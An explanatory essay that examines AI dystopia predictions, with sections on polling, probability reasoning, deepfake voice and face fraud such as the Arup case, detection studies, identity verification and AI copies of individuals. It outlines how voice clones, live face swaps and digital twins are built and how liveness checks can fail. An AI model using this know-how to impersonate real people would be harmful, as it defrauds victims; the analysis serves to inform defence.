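# AI dystopias examined: stolen identities, superhuman machines, war and mass unemployment

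## What is predicted, and how a prediction can be tested

An AI dystopia is an imagined future in which artificial intelligence (AI) leaves most people much worse off, or dead. Novelists and playwrights have imagined such futures since at least the 1920s. More recently, historians, economists and AI engineers have begun to forecast them. Four forecasts are common: AI will take over people's identities, surpass human intelligence and get out of control, start wars, and leave most people without work.

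The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that "our identity will collapse" if people keep defining themselves by their ability to think in words, according to The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, warned an audience in Toronto that November of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, produced new evidence relevant to the war prediction by having AI systems play the leaders of nuclear powers in simulated crises. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

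Each of the four predictions combines several claims. "Taking over identities" can mean that a criminal imitates someone's face and voice, that a company builds a working copy of a person, or that people lose their sense of who they are. A bank can count the transfers its customers made because a faked voice deceived them, but nobody has a way to measure the loss of a sense of identity.

Most of the systems behind these warnings are language models. A language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers tune by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. They then train it further by giving higher scores to helpful answers and correct solutions. Given a prompt, the finished model produces text, code or a decision, one fragment at a time. Engineers use the word "agent" for the same kind of model run in a loop. Surrounding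 software gives the model a task, carries out whatever action it picks (opening a web page, running a program, sending an email), returns the result and prompts it for the next action, until the task is finished or someone stops it. An agent in this sense needs only a task and some tools, not a will of its own. Harari uses the word more broadly. In the session transcript, Digital Watch Observatory's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he calls AI an agent because it can "make decisions by itself".

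### How many people expect this

No pollster seems to have asked the public about all four predictions in 2026, so the evidence comes from separate polls of uneven quality. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys, using only those with probability samples, where the pollster picks people at random instead of letting them sign up. To show why, he cites a sign-up poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

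Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. Only 9% of Americans take the positive side when Pew or Gallup offers them a middle answer, while 34% do when Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more good or more harm. The margin of sampling error in the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) poll, another of Roser's five, is 2 points. The 25-point gap between good polls is therefore mostly due to the different questions.

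Most respondents expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, however pollsters ask. McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed in June expect AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while only 5% expect more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expect fewer jobs within ten years. Expecting fewer jobs is still far from the popular prediction that most people will have none. A British survey came closer to that prediction. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 57% of the public expected widespread unemployment and 22% expected jobs to disappear fast enough to cause civil unrest.

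Polls on AI and human survival give different figures because they ask different questions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This doesn't measure how many people expect that outcome, since a person can be very concerned about a 2% risk. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument, in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of the same voters put AI among their top two issues. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

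Evidence on the rest is thinner. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults to compare AI with professionals on various tasks. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better, and 28% expected it to be better in ten years. For complex ethical decisions, 13% expected AI to be better in ten years. These numbers are rough because YouGov recruits from a panel that people join by choice, but they suggest the public expects surprisingly little change in what AI can do.

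The closest survey question to stolen identities is about privacy. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over ten years. The closest figure on war comes from a survey of specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, where 54% of respondents expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. The group was small, as the title of the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* shows.

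### Possible, plausible, probable

Arguments about these futures often go wrong because people use "possible", "plausible" and "probable" interchangeably. An outcome is possible if nothing known rules it out, a standard so weak that nearly every AI dystopia meets it. An outcome is plausible if someone can also name the causal steps that would lead to it, and each step has some support. It is probable if it is more likely than not within a stated period, so a claim that something is probable needs a numerical estimate and a date.

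It is possible that a language model could help to start a nuclear war. The scenario becomes plausible once somebody explains how it could happen: officials consult the model in a crisis, the model recommends escalation, the officials have too little time to doubt it, and the other side responds in kind. Calling the scenario probable would require knowing how often each of those steps happens, and nobody has the data.

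A scenario is a description of a future made of several steps that must all occur. A step is speculative if neither an observation nor a worked-out mechanism supports it. Speculating is legitimate, since it is how people notice dangers early. It becomes a problem when a speculative step seems better supported than it is because it sits between two well-supported ones.

### Why a detailed story feels likelier

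Adding detail to a story never makes it more likely. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A. The second number is at most one, so the result can't be higher than the chance of A alone. Yet people tend to find the more detailed story more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented this error in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) and called it the conjunction fallacy.

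In their best-known experiment, they described Linda to university students as a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who was outspoken, very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second option, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

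In another experiment, closer to the present subject, Tversky and Kahneman questioned two groups at a 1982 conference of professional forecasters. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year, and the other for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The forecasters put the probability of a suspension alone at about 0.14% and of an invasion and a suspension together at about 0.47%, over three times as high. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break in relations easier to imagine.

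Some psychologists think the experiments make people look more foolish than they are. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that many participants take "probable" to mean something like "fits the description", which is reasonable in conversation. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that fewer people make the error when asked for counts. About two thirds of participants gave the larger figure for the combination when asked what percentage of men had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one. Only a quarter did when asked how many men out of 100. So the error is avoidable, and "in how many of 100 futures like this one?" is a good question to ask about any dystopia. But the forecasters in 1982 gave numerical probabilities as part of their job, and they still made the error.

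American unemployment is more likely to pass 15% by 2032 than it is to pass 15% by then with AI agents taking over accounting and legal research and firms no longer hiring graduates. The shorter prediction covers every future in the longer one, plus those in which a banking crisis or a pandemic causes the unemployment. It is therefore more likely to come true, even though the longer one sounds more realistic.

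A story should raise a listener's estimate only if it describes a route to the outcome that he or she had never considered. The estimate for the outcome by any route should then rise too, and stay above the estimate for the story.

### Steps and routes

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. So even when every step is likely, the whole scenario is about twice as likely not to happen as to happen. The result depends heavily on the chance given to each step. It rises to 59% if each step has a 90% chance, and falls to 8% if each has a 60% chance.

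This arithmetic is easy to misuse. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. Silver multiplied correctly, but his inputs were poor, because a candidate who has already survived three stages has shown a strength that should raise his odds at the fourth. The probability of each step has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. A sceptic who forgets this can make almost any future look negligible by dividing it into enough steps.

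The other correction is that an outcome may come about in more than one way. Suppose three independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to the same disaster. The chance that none of them does is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the chance that at least one does is about 27%. Refuting one route, which is what most rebuttals of AI dystopias do, lowers that chance only to 19%.

Independence is a strong assumption here, since the routes to an AI disaster tend to share causes. Suppose all three routes need AI systems of a certain ability, there is a 20% chance that anyone builds such systems, and each route then has an independent 50% chance of leading to disaster. Each route still has a 10% chance overall. But the chance of at least one disaster is now 20% × 87.5%, or 17.5%, because in most futures nobody builds the systems and none of the routes is possible. If somebody does build them,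 the risk rises to 87.5%. Under these assumptions, an observer would learn far more by watching for the shared cause than by studying any one route.

Shared causes can make a whole chain of steps more likely. Five steps that each have an 80% chance when considered alone would all happen about 33% of the time if they were unrelated. If a single cause drove them all, so that they happened or failed together, the chance of the whole chain would be 80%. A forecaster therefore has to check whether the steps share causes before multiplying their chances.

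### Grades of evidence

The probabilities in those examples are invented, as they are in most arguments about AI. The steps in a real argument seldom have known probabilities, but we can nearly always say what kind of support each one has, and four grades are enough to classify it.

| Grade | What earns it | Example of a step |
|---|---|---|
| Documented in the world | Court files, official statistics, company disclosures or similar records of it happening outside a laboratory | A criminal obtains money with a copied voice |
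| Shown in tests | Researchers have produced it under conditions they arranged | A language model playing a head of state orders a nuclear strike |
| Argued from theory | Stated premises and reasoning lead to it, but nobody has observed it | A state attacks a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive lead in AI |
| Speculative | Someone has described it, without observation or worked-out mechanism | A society forgets who it is because machines write most of its words |

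Each grade applies to a single step, not to a whole scenario, and a scenario is no better supported than its weakest step. A grade is also not a probability, since a documented event can be extremely rare and a theoretical argument can be close to conclusive.

Different kinds of evidence also support different conclusions. A count of incidents proves that something happens and sets a minimum for how often. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many times it could have happened, and a rising count may only mean that more victims are reporting. A controlled experiment can establish cause and effect because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest steady, as Tversky and Kahneman did when they added the invasion of Poland, but the effect may not hold outside the experiment. A simulation such as Payne's can expose a failure that nobody had thought of. However, the frequency of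 nuclear strikes in a simulation depends heavily on its rules and the choices it offers, so it can't be taken as the frequency to expect in the real world.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's expert survey, the median best guess for when artificial general intelligence would arrive was 2032. The term roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A third of respondents expected humans to lose control of AI irreversibly within ten years, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people or more. These answers deserve attention as a sign of how worried specialists are, but their accuracy is hard to judge. Forecasters build a track record by answering questions whose outcomes become known, and nobody has a track record of predicting whether humans will lose control of AI.

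To make a prediction testable, the forecaster has to name an outcome, a way of measuring it and a date. Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs comes fairly close. Christiano's prediction has a date, but "high risk" is not a number. Even a stated 30% chance would not be disproved if three years passed without the event, since an event with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen. Harari's prediction is conditional and has no date.

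The practical way around this is to test the steps, by asking how much more likely each new observation would be if the scenario were on course than if it were not. Someone who gives a scenario a 20% chance puts the odds at one to four. An observation three times as likely if the scenario is on course raises the odds to three to four, or 43%. An observation equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming it looks. For example, companies might blame AI for layoffs whether software had replaced the staff or they only wanted a respectable excuse. A fall in employment confined to the occupations where AI can do most of the work would be much harder to explain by other causes.

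## Faking a real person's face and voice

The prediction that AI will take over people's identities starts from impersonation, a crime that police already record. The fraudster pretends to be a particular real person to someone who will act on the pretence. News reports often lump impersonation together with two other crimes. In one, a thief uses someone's credentials, such as a stolen password, and never has to look or sound like the owner. In the other, a fraudster creates what banks call a synthetic identity by opening an account for a person who doesn't exist, perhaps with an invented name attached to a real identity number.

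Criminals sometimes combine identity theft with faked faces. In August 2023 Hong Kong police arrested nine people over a scheme to steal identities and apply for online loans with a face-swapping program. The scheme involved HK$200,000 (about US$26,000), according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024. The distinction between stealing an identity and faking a face or voice still matters because they require different defences. Changing a stolen password, for example, locks out the thief but doesn't stop someone from using a copied voice.

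### How a fraudster copies a person

A deepfake is a recording or image, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they didn't. The cheapest kind is a voice clone, synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person.

To clone a voice, the fraudster needs a recording of the target, such as a conference talk on YouTube. A program reduces the recording to a list of numbers that represent the voice's distinguishing features, such as pitch, timbre and accent. The fraudster then types a sentence, and a speech generator uses those numbers to turn the text into speech that resembles the target's. The generator has already learned from many other speakers how people talk in general, so it needs only a short sample to capture what is distinctive about the target.

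Cloning a voice is cheap. In January 2024, a magician named Paul Carpenter cloned President Biden's voice for a $150 fee, using a service that costs as little as $5 a month. The political consultant Steven Kramer had the result sent to an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters, telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, as Barrington, Cooper and Farid recount in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024).

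Swapping a face during a live video call takes a little more equipment. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that need one public photograph and a consumer graphics card. For each frame from the attacker's webcam, the software locates the face and works out its pose and expression. It then draws the target's face in the same pose and blends it into the picture. A virtual camera, software that other programs treat as an ordinary webcam, feeds the altered picture into the call. The attacker supplies the movements and words, so the fake can answer questions, but it lacks the real person's knowledge. Supplying that would take something closer to a digital twin, an AI model that answers as that person would.

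To steal money with a convincing fake, a fraudster also needs a channel the victim trusts, such as a work video call, and a pretext that explains both the request and the hurry. The victim must have the authority to pay, and the payment process must not require them to confirm the request through a separate channel.

### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a London-based engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It concerned a secret transaction, the South China Morning Post reported. The employee joined a video call, where he saw what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and he put aside his initial suspicions, according to Fortune (2024). Over about a week he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts.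 He then checked with head office and learned that nobody there had asked for the money. Police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

The pretext of secrecy was clever because it gave the employee a reason not to mention the payments to anyone. He could have checked the request before the first transfer by calling the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory, but he contacted head office only after the fifteenth. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, stresses that the criminals compromised none of the firm's systems. In the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*, he prefers to call the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering".

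Police investigators believe that the fraudster in the Arup case prepared the video beforehand from public footage and that the employee never interacted with anyone on the call, so an unexpected question might have exposed the fraud. The Hong Kong government told legislators that the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. The police account doesn't support the common claim that Arup proves criminals can hold a live conversation behind somebody else's face. Something similar happened at another company in the city in May 2024, when a fake chief financial officer spent nearly 30 minutes on a video call with an employee and told them to transfer almost HK$4 million. Police think the fraudster was playing altered recordings in that case too.

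### How common it is

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* gives the fullest official count. It covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and includes AI for the first time. People filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.877 billion. AI came up in 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%), which accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of the losses.

| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses to that type |
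|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

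These are the main types. Even the full list adds up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, so the totals include cases it leaves out.

Most of the money lost to AI-linked scams has little to do with copying anyone the victim knows. Investment scams make up 71% of these losses. In those scams, AI may write thousands of slightly different chat messages or produce a video of a celebrity recommending a fund. Only the video is impersonation, and the FBI doesn't separate the two. The categories closest to the popular fear are business email compromise, where a criminal poses as a boss or supplier, and "distress" scams, where someone who sounds like a relative begs for money. AI-linked losses were about $30 million in the first and just over $5 million in the second, which together is less than 0.2% of all reported losses. Cases where nobody mentioned AI accounted for 99% of the money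 lost to business email compromise, which suggests that a plausible email is still enough.

The figures also don't show that AI is used to target older people in particular. People aged 60 and over bore 39% of the AI-linked losses and 37% of all losses.

The FBI's count of AI-related complaints is probably too low. It includes a complaint only if the victim noticed the AI and mentioned it, and victims don't notice a good clone. Many victims also never complain to the FBI. The FBI argues that victims must often be missing the AI, because all investment scams together took over $8 billion while those with a reported AI link took $632 million. But the same gap would appear if most investment scams simply didn't use AI. There may be some overcounting too. Victims can suspect AI where there was none, and a swindler selling shares in an imaginary AI company might prompt an "AI-related" complaint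 without using any AI.

Companies that sell fraud detection publish much more dramatic numbers. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, repeat two typical ones: deepfake incidents in financial technology rose 700% in 2023, and AI-enabled fraud in the United States could cost $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The second is a projection by the consultancy Deloitte. Its 2023 figure nearly equals the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime that year, so it can hardly be a count of losses where someone had identified AI.

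A percentage rise means little without the starting number, since going from one case to eight is also a rise of 700%. A vendor also counts more cases when it gains customers or improves its detector, and it profits from alarm. When a Hong Kong legislator cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in early 2024, the Hong Kong government replied that police had received three cases since they began counting in 2023. Someone who hears only "tenfold" will imagine far more cases than that, though police figures do miss many.

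### What people can hear and see

The low counts would be little comfort if the fakes had become undetectable and criminals had just been slow to adopt them. The best-designed test of how well people can detect fake voices by ear is by Barrington and colleagues, who cloned the voices of 220 American speakers and recruited 604 listeners for two experiments.

In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some clips might be AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener made that judgement only 11% of the time. In the other experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI. They correctly identified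 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In later experiments, people were even worse at telling cloned voices from real ones. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) made each clone from about four minutes of speech. Their 50 listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had edited breaths, clicks and hesitations out of all the recordings, which removed some clues that a phone call might contain.

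Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested how well 172 people aged 18 to 30 could tell AI-generated faces and voices from real ones. Participants classified 54% of voices and 65% of faces correctly. Those who did well on faces weren't reliably better on voices, and their confidence didn't predict their accuracy on voices. The voices came from Lavan's set, so the 54% is less of an independent confirmation than it seems. The AI faces didn't show real people, so the face results are more relevant to synthetic identities than to impersonation. The same is true of much of the older work on still images. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake faces, and in many of them untrained people did little better than guess.

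The most startling result, from *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), is also the least reliable. Its 22 listeners heard 16 scam-call openings and correctly told human from AI 37.5% of the time, worse than chance. They mistook most of the AI clips for human and most of the human clips for AI. But the clips used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so one stilted human reader could account for much of the result. The AI voices were also stock voices, not clones. Lavan's listeners had far less trouble with stock voices, judging 41% of them to be human, compared with 81% of real voices.

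All these listeners were judging strangers' voices. A mother who has known her son's voice for decades might do better, though a bad phone line and a story about a car crash would make it harder. People in an experiment have also agreed to pay attention and often know that some clips are fake, whereas someone answering the phone at work has no such warning.

Even Barrington's comparatively good listeners would be poor at screening calls. Suppose one call in 1,000 to a bank uses a cloned voice, and staff flag calls by ear as accurately as those listeners did. They would catch 61% of the clones but also flag a third of the genuine customers. Only about one flagged call in 540 would be fake, so the staff would soon stop flagging calls.

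### Other ways to prove identity

The evidence that people cannot hear the difference between a real voice and a fake one is much stronger than the case that nobody can prove who they are any more. Recognising a familiar voice was always a convenient shortcut for checking identity, and several stronger methods don't depend on it.

Calling back is the simplest defense. The employee hangs up and dials a number they already had. Even a perfect clone doesn't help the fraudster, because the call goes to the real person's phone. Calling back fails if the employee takes the number from the fraudster's own email, or if a criminal has persuaded the phone company to move the number to another SIM card. The FBI recorded 971 complaints of such SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17 million.

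A code word agreed in advance works for families, who have no directory or finance department. It costs nothing, but people forget it or blurt it out, and anyone who overhears it can use it.

Cryptographic keys are the strongest of these methods. A phone or security device stores a secret number, the private key, and the bank holds a matching public key. When the customer logs in, the bank sends a new random number. The device combines it with the private key to produce a signature, which the bank checks against the public key. With current key lengths, nobody has a practical way to forge the signature, and better voice cloning doesn't help because the check doesn't involve the customer's voice. An old signature is useless because the random number changes with every login.

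The signature proves that the right device took part, so it is only as reliable as the procedure that tied the device to the person. Customers who lose their phones must prove who they are in some other way, often by showing their face to a camera, and an impostor can then use a deepfake again.

Banks try to protect this step with liveness tests, which ask the customer to turn their head, smile or cover part of their face. Hong Kong police recommend a similar check to anyone who doubts a video call. Firc and colleagues tested this approach in 108 sessions, 72 of them live face swaps, using software to detect flaws in the picture. The full system let through two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. When people held still, the software gave a randomly chosen attack a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session 88% of the time. This rose to 99% when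 they made random movements.

Covering the face with a hand, a popular trick for exposing fakes, made attacks with one of the two programs harder to detect, probably because the researchers had switched on its feature for handling objects in front of the face. Only six people took part, so the exact rates mean little, but the result shows how quickly advice such as "ask them to wave a hand" can go out of date.

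Stricter face checks, one response to deepfakes, also shut out some real people who can't complete them. Oommen and Sharma analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 blind and low-vision Americans about proving their identity to government services. Many couldn't take the required selfie or photograph a document without help, so they had to share private details with somebody else. Early in 2025 the Social Security Administration stopped verifying identity by phone for many services, then partly reversed the change after protests.

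In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a more ambitious idea called personhood credentials. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person and gives each person only one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. This method, called a zero-knowledge proof, also lets each site see a different pseudonym, so two sites can't link their records of the same person. The proposal targets crowds of fake accounts, or what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "counterfeit people".

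A credential proving that its holder is a person would not have helped Arup, because the fraudster was presumably human and could have held a valid one. It would not have shown whether the caller was the chief financial officer.

Critics also object on privacy grounds. To give each person only one credential, the issuer needs some way to recognise people who apply twice, and the obvious way is to keep biometric data. Regulators in several places, including Spain and Hong Kong, have ordered World, a company that scans irises for this purpose, to stop. Critics also worry that once the credential exists, every website will ask for it, and people without one will lose access to ordinary life online. Pseudonyms protect a dissident only as long as the issuer keeps its promises and the software works as described. The designers propose several competing issuers and strict limits on what each one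 stores, which would reduce these risks but not remove them.

People who have dealt with each other before can still prove who they are, because they can agree in advance on a phone number, a code word or a cryptographic key. The claim that identity can no longer be proved is closer to the truth for strangers and the public. A voter who hears the president on a robocall can't call him back to confirm it was him, and neither can someone watching a leaked video. Such fakes matter most during international crises, when there is little time to check them.

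### Likeness and deepfake law

Fraud is a crime with or without AI, so the newer laws mainly cover copying a person's likeness and disclosing the use of AI. In the United States, rights over one's own face and voice come largely from state law. Tennessee extended its law to cover voices in 2024. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act's original text set this requirement to start in August 2026. Mainland China's rules on labelling AI-made content took effect on 1 September 2025, according to a legislator's question that the Hong Kong government published in July 2026.

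Labels do little against fraudsters, who won't apply them. Prosecutors have to find the culprit first, and may still fail to win a conviction. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million over the Biden calls, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges. The telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. Penalties for carriers and platforms may matter more, because these companies are easier to find and have the money to pay.

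### Figures to watch

The FBI's count of AI complaints will probably rise in its next report, if only because more victims have learned to mention AI. Total losses to business email compromise, which were $3.05 billion in 2025, are more informative because they don't depend on victims noticing that AI was used. If those losses rose sharply and the share linked to AI rose well above the present 1%, the change would be hard to explain by better reporting alone.

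Fraud cases in Hong Kong fell by 2.9% in 2025, the first annual fall since 2019, while online investment scams rose by nearly 60%, according to TVB News' *Fraud cases in Hong Kong fell by 2.9 percent last year* (2026). Neither figure counts deepfakes separately, but the total would probably not have fallen if impersonation were overwhelming the city's defences.

Judging a face check requires both the share of fakes that get through and the share of genuine customers turned away. A bank can always improve one at the expense of the other, so a vendor who quotes only one has said very little. If both rose year after year, face checks would be getting worse at telling fakes from real customers. It would be worse still if a growing number of victims lost money even after calling back on a known number or receiving a valid cryptographic signature. The FBI's tables on AI don't count such cases separately.

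## Building an AI copy of a particular person

A fraudster with a voice clone still has to guess what the real person would say. A digital twin takes over that part too.

"AI will take your identity" can mean that a program passes as a human being, passes as you to strangers, passes as you to your friends, predicts your choices, or actually is you. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another. A chatbot with an invented personality can seem human without resembling any particular person, and a program could predict your vote in every election without writing like you. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, notes that nearly all the published evidence is about either seeming human in a short chat or matching a person's answers to questionnaires.

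### How developers build a digital twin

The simplest method is prompting, where the developer gives the model material about the person and tells it to imitate them. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of two-hour interviews, averaging about 6,500 words each. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used each person's answers to more than 500 survey questions.

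Ten years of text messages are too much to put in every prompt, so developers use retrieval. Software cuts the archive into chunks and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also turns the current conversation into numbers, finds the chunks with the most similar numbers, and pastes them into the prompt. For *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), the lead author had a copy of himself built from an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The software retrieved 50 chunks for each reply, and each call to the model cost about four cents.

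Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer shows it thousands of real conversations, each cut off just before the person replied, and adjusts its parameters until it tends to produce the reply the person sent. This is also cheap, as Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) spent less than $5 on computing per copy in *IMPersona*. Training on 500 examples was enough to match the best copy they could make by prompting.

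Fine-tuning mostly captures how someone writes, and retrieval captures what they think. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, asked their copies of one volunteer what films he or she liked. The fine-tuned model gave a short, casual answer about mysteries and science fiction. The model with retrieval named *The Lord of the Rings*, but phrased its answer less like the volunteer. People who knew the volunteer were most convinced by copies that combined the two methods.

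### Passing as a human being

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. If judges couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the machine about half the time.

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran a Turing test with nearly 500 participants, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*. After five minutes of chat, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time, far more often than expected by chance. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. In a repeat with 205 new participants and 15-minute chats, judges still picked GPT-5 59% of the time, according to Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026).

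These results depended on the prompt, which told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet slang. Without it, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36%. Judges took typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, so the model did better by seeming less capable than it was.

Tests have therefore shown that a program can pass as a human. But the introverted young person the models imitated was invented, so the judges couldn't have known that person.

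### Strangers and friends

Guo's team had over ten years of a volunteer's private messages. They showed judges the volunteer's real answer to a question among answers from five AI copies, and asked them to rank the answers by how likely each was to be real. Five judges were strangers who had read only a basic profile covering the volunteer's work, education and demographics. Seven had known the volunteer for at least three years.

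The strangers ranked one of the copies first more often than the real answer. The acquaintances ranked the real answer first most often, and its lead over the best copy was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). The strangers' favourite was a copy without any fine-tuning, a type the acquaintances found among the least convincing. This makes sense because a stranger can only judge whether an answer suits the profile. Passing as you to people who have never met you is probably not much harder than passing as human. The study had only one volunteer, and it used a small model, so a stronger one might fool the acquaintances too.

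Shi and colleagues tested copies of 12 people on 114 judges who knew them. Each judge had three-minute text chats, some with the real person and some with a copy, and said after each chat whether they had been talking to a human.

| Who was replying | Share of chats in which judges said "human" |
|---|---|
| The real person | 71% |
| Best fine-tuned copy, with retrieval | 44% |
| Best prompted copy, with retrieval | 25% |

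A perfect copy would score about 71%, as real people did, not 50%, because suspicious judges rejected their own friends in 29% of chats. The 44% is therefore 27 points short, which is a large gap, but a copy that fools people who know you in four chats out of ten would already be very useful to a fraudster.

How often the judges texted the person mattered more than how close they were. Even siblings struggled if they rarely texted each other. Judges did well when they asked about current events or where the person was at that moment. An agent can't look up what the person can see from their window, but it can look up the news, so questions about current events will probably stop working.

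### The Personal Imitation Game

Wellyanto and colleagues designed the Personal Imitation Game to test whether a machine imitates you better than your friends can, which neither of those studies tested. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players, the target and an impersonator, and has to pick the target. They discuss a topic such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid personal questions that would give the answer away. When 10 groups of three people who knew each other played, the interrogator picked the target in 17 of 30 rounds.

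The team then tested the AI copy on 20 friends of the lead author, who had known him for two to 13 years and didn't know that an AI was playing. In ten rounds, the copy took the author's place while one of his friends tried to imitate him. The interrogator picked the copy as the real author in seven of them. In another 20 rounds, the author played against the copy, and the interrogator picked him in 13.

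The samples are too small to show that the AI imitates the author better than his friends do but worse than he does himself. If every interrogator had tossed a coin, a result at least as lopsided as seven out of ten, in either direction, would occur 34% of the time. For 13 out of 20, the figure is 26%. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5%, which would have required at least nine out of ten, or 15 out of 20.

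The results don't show that the copy is indistinguishable from the author either. The 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. If friends could pick him out 65% of the time, the team would have needed roughly 85 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting that ability.

More rounds would not fix every problem. The people in the all-human games did no better than chance either, so ten minutes of talk about an elephant may reveal too little about anyone. The author also had to play two games at once against the copy, which probably made it harder for him to seem like himself.

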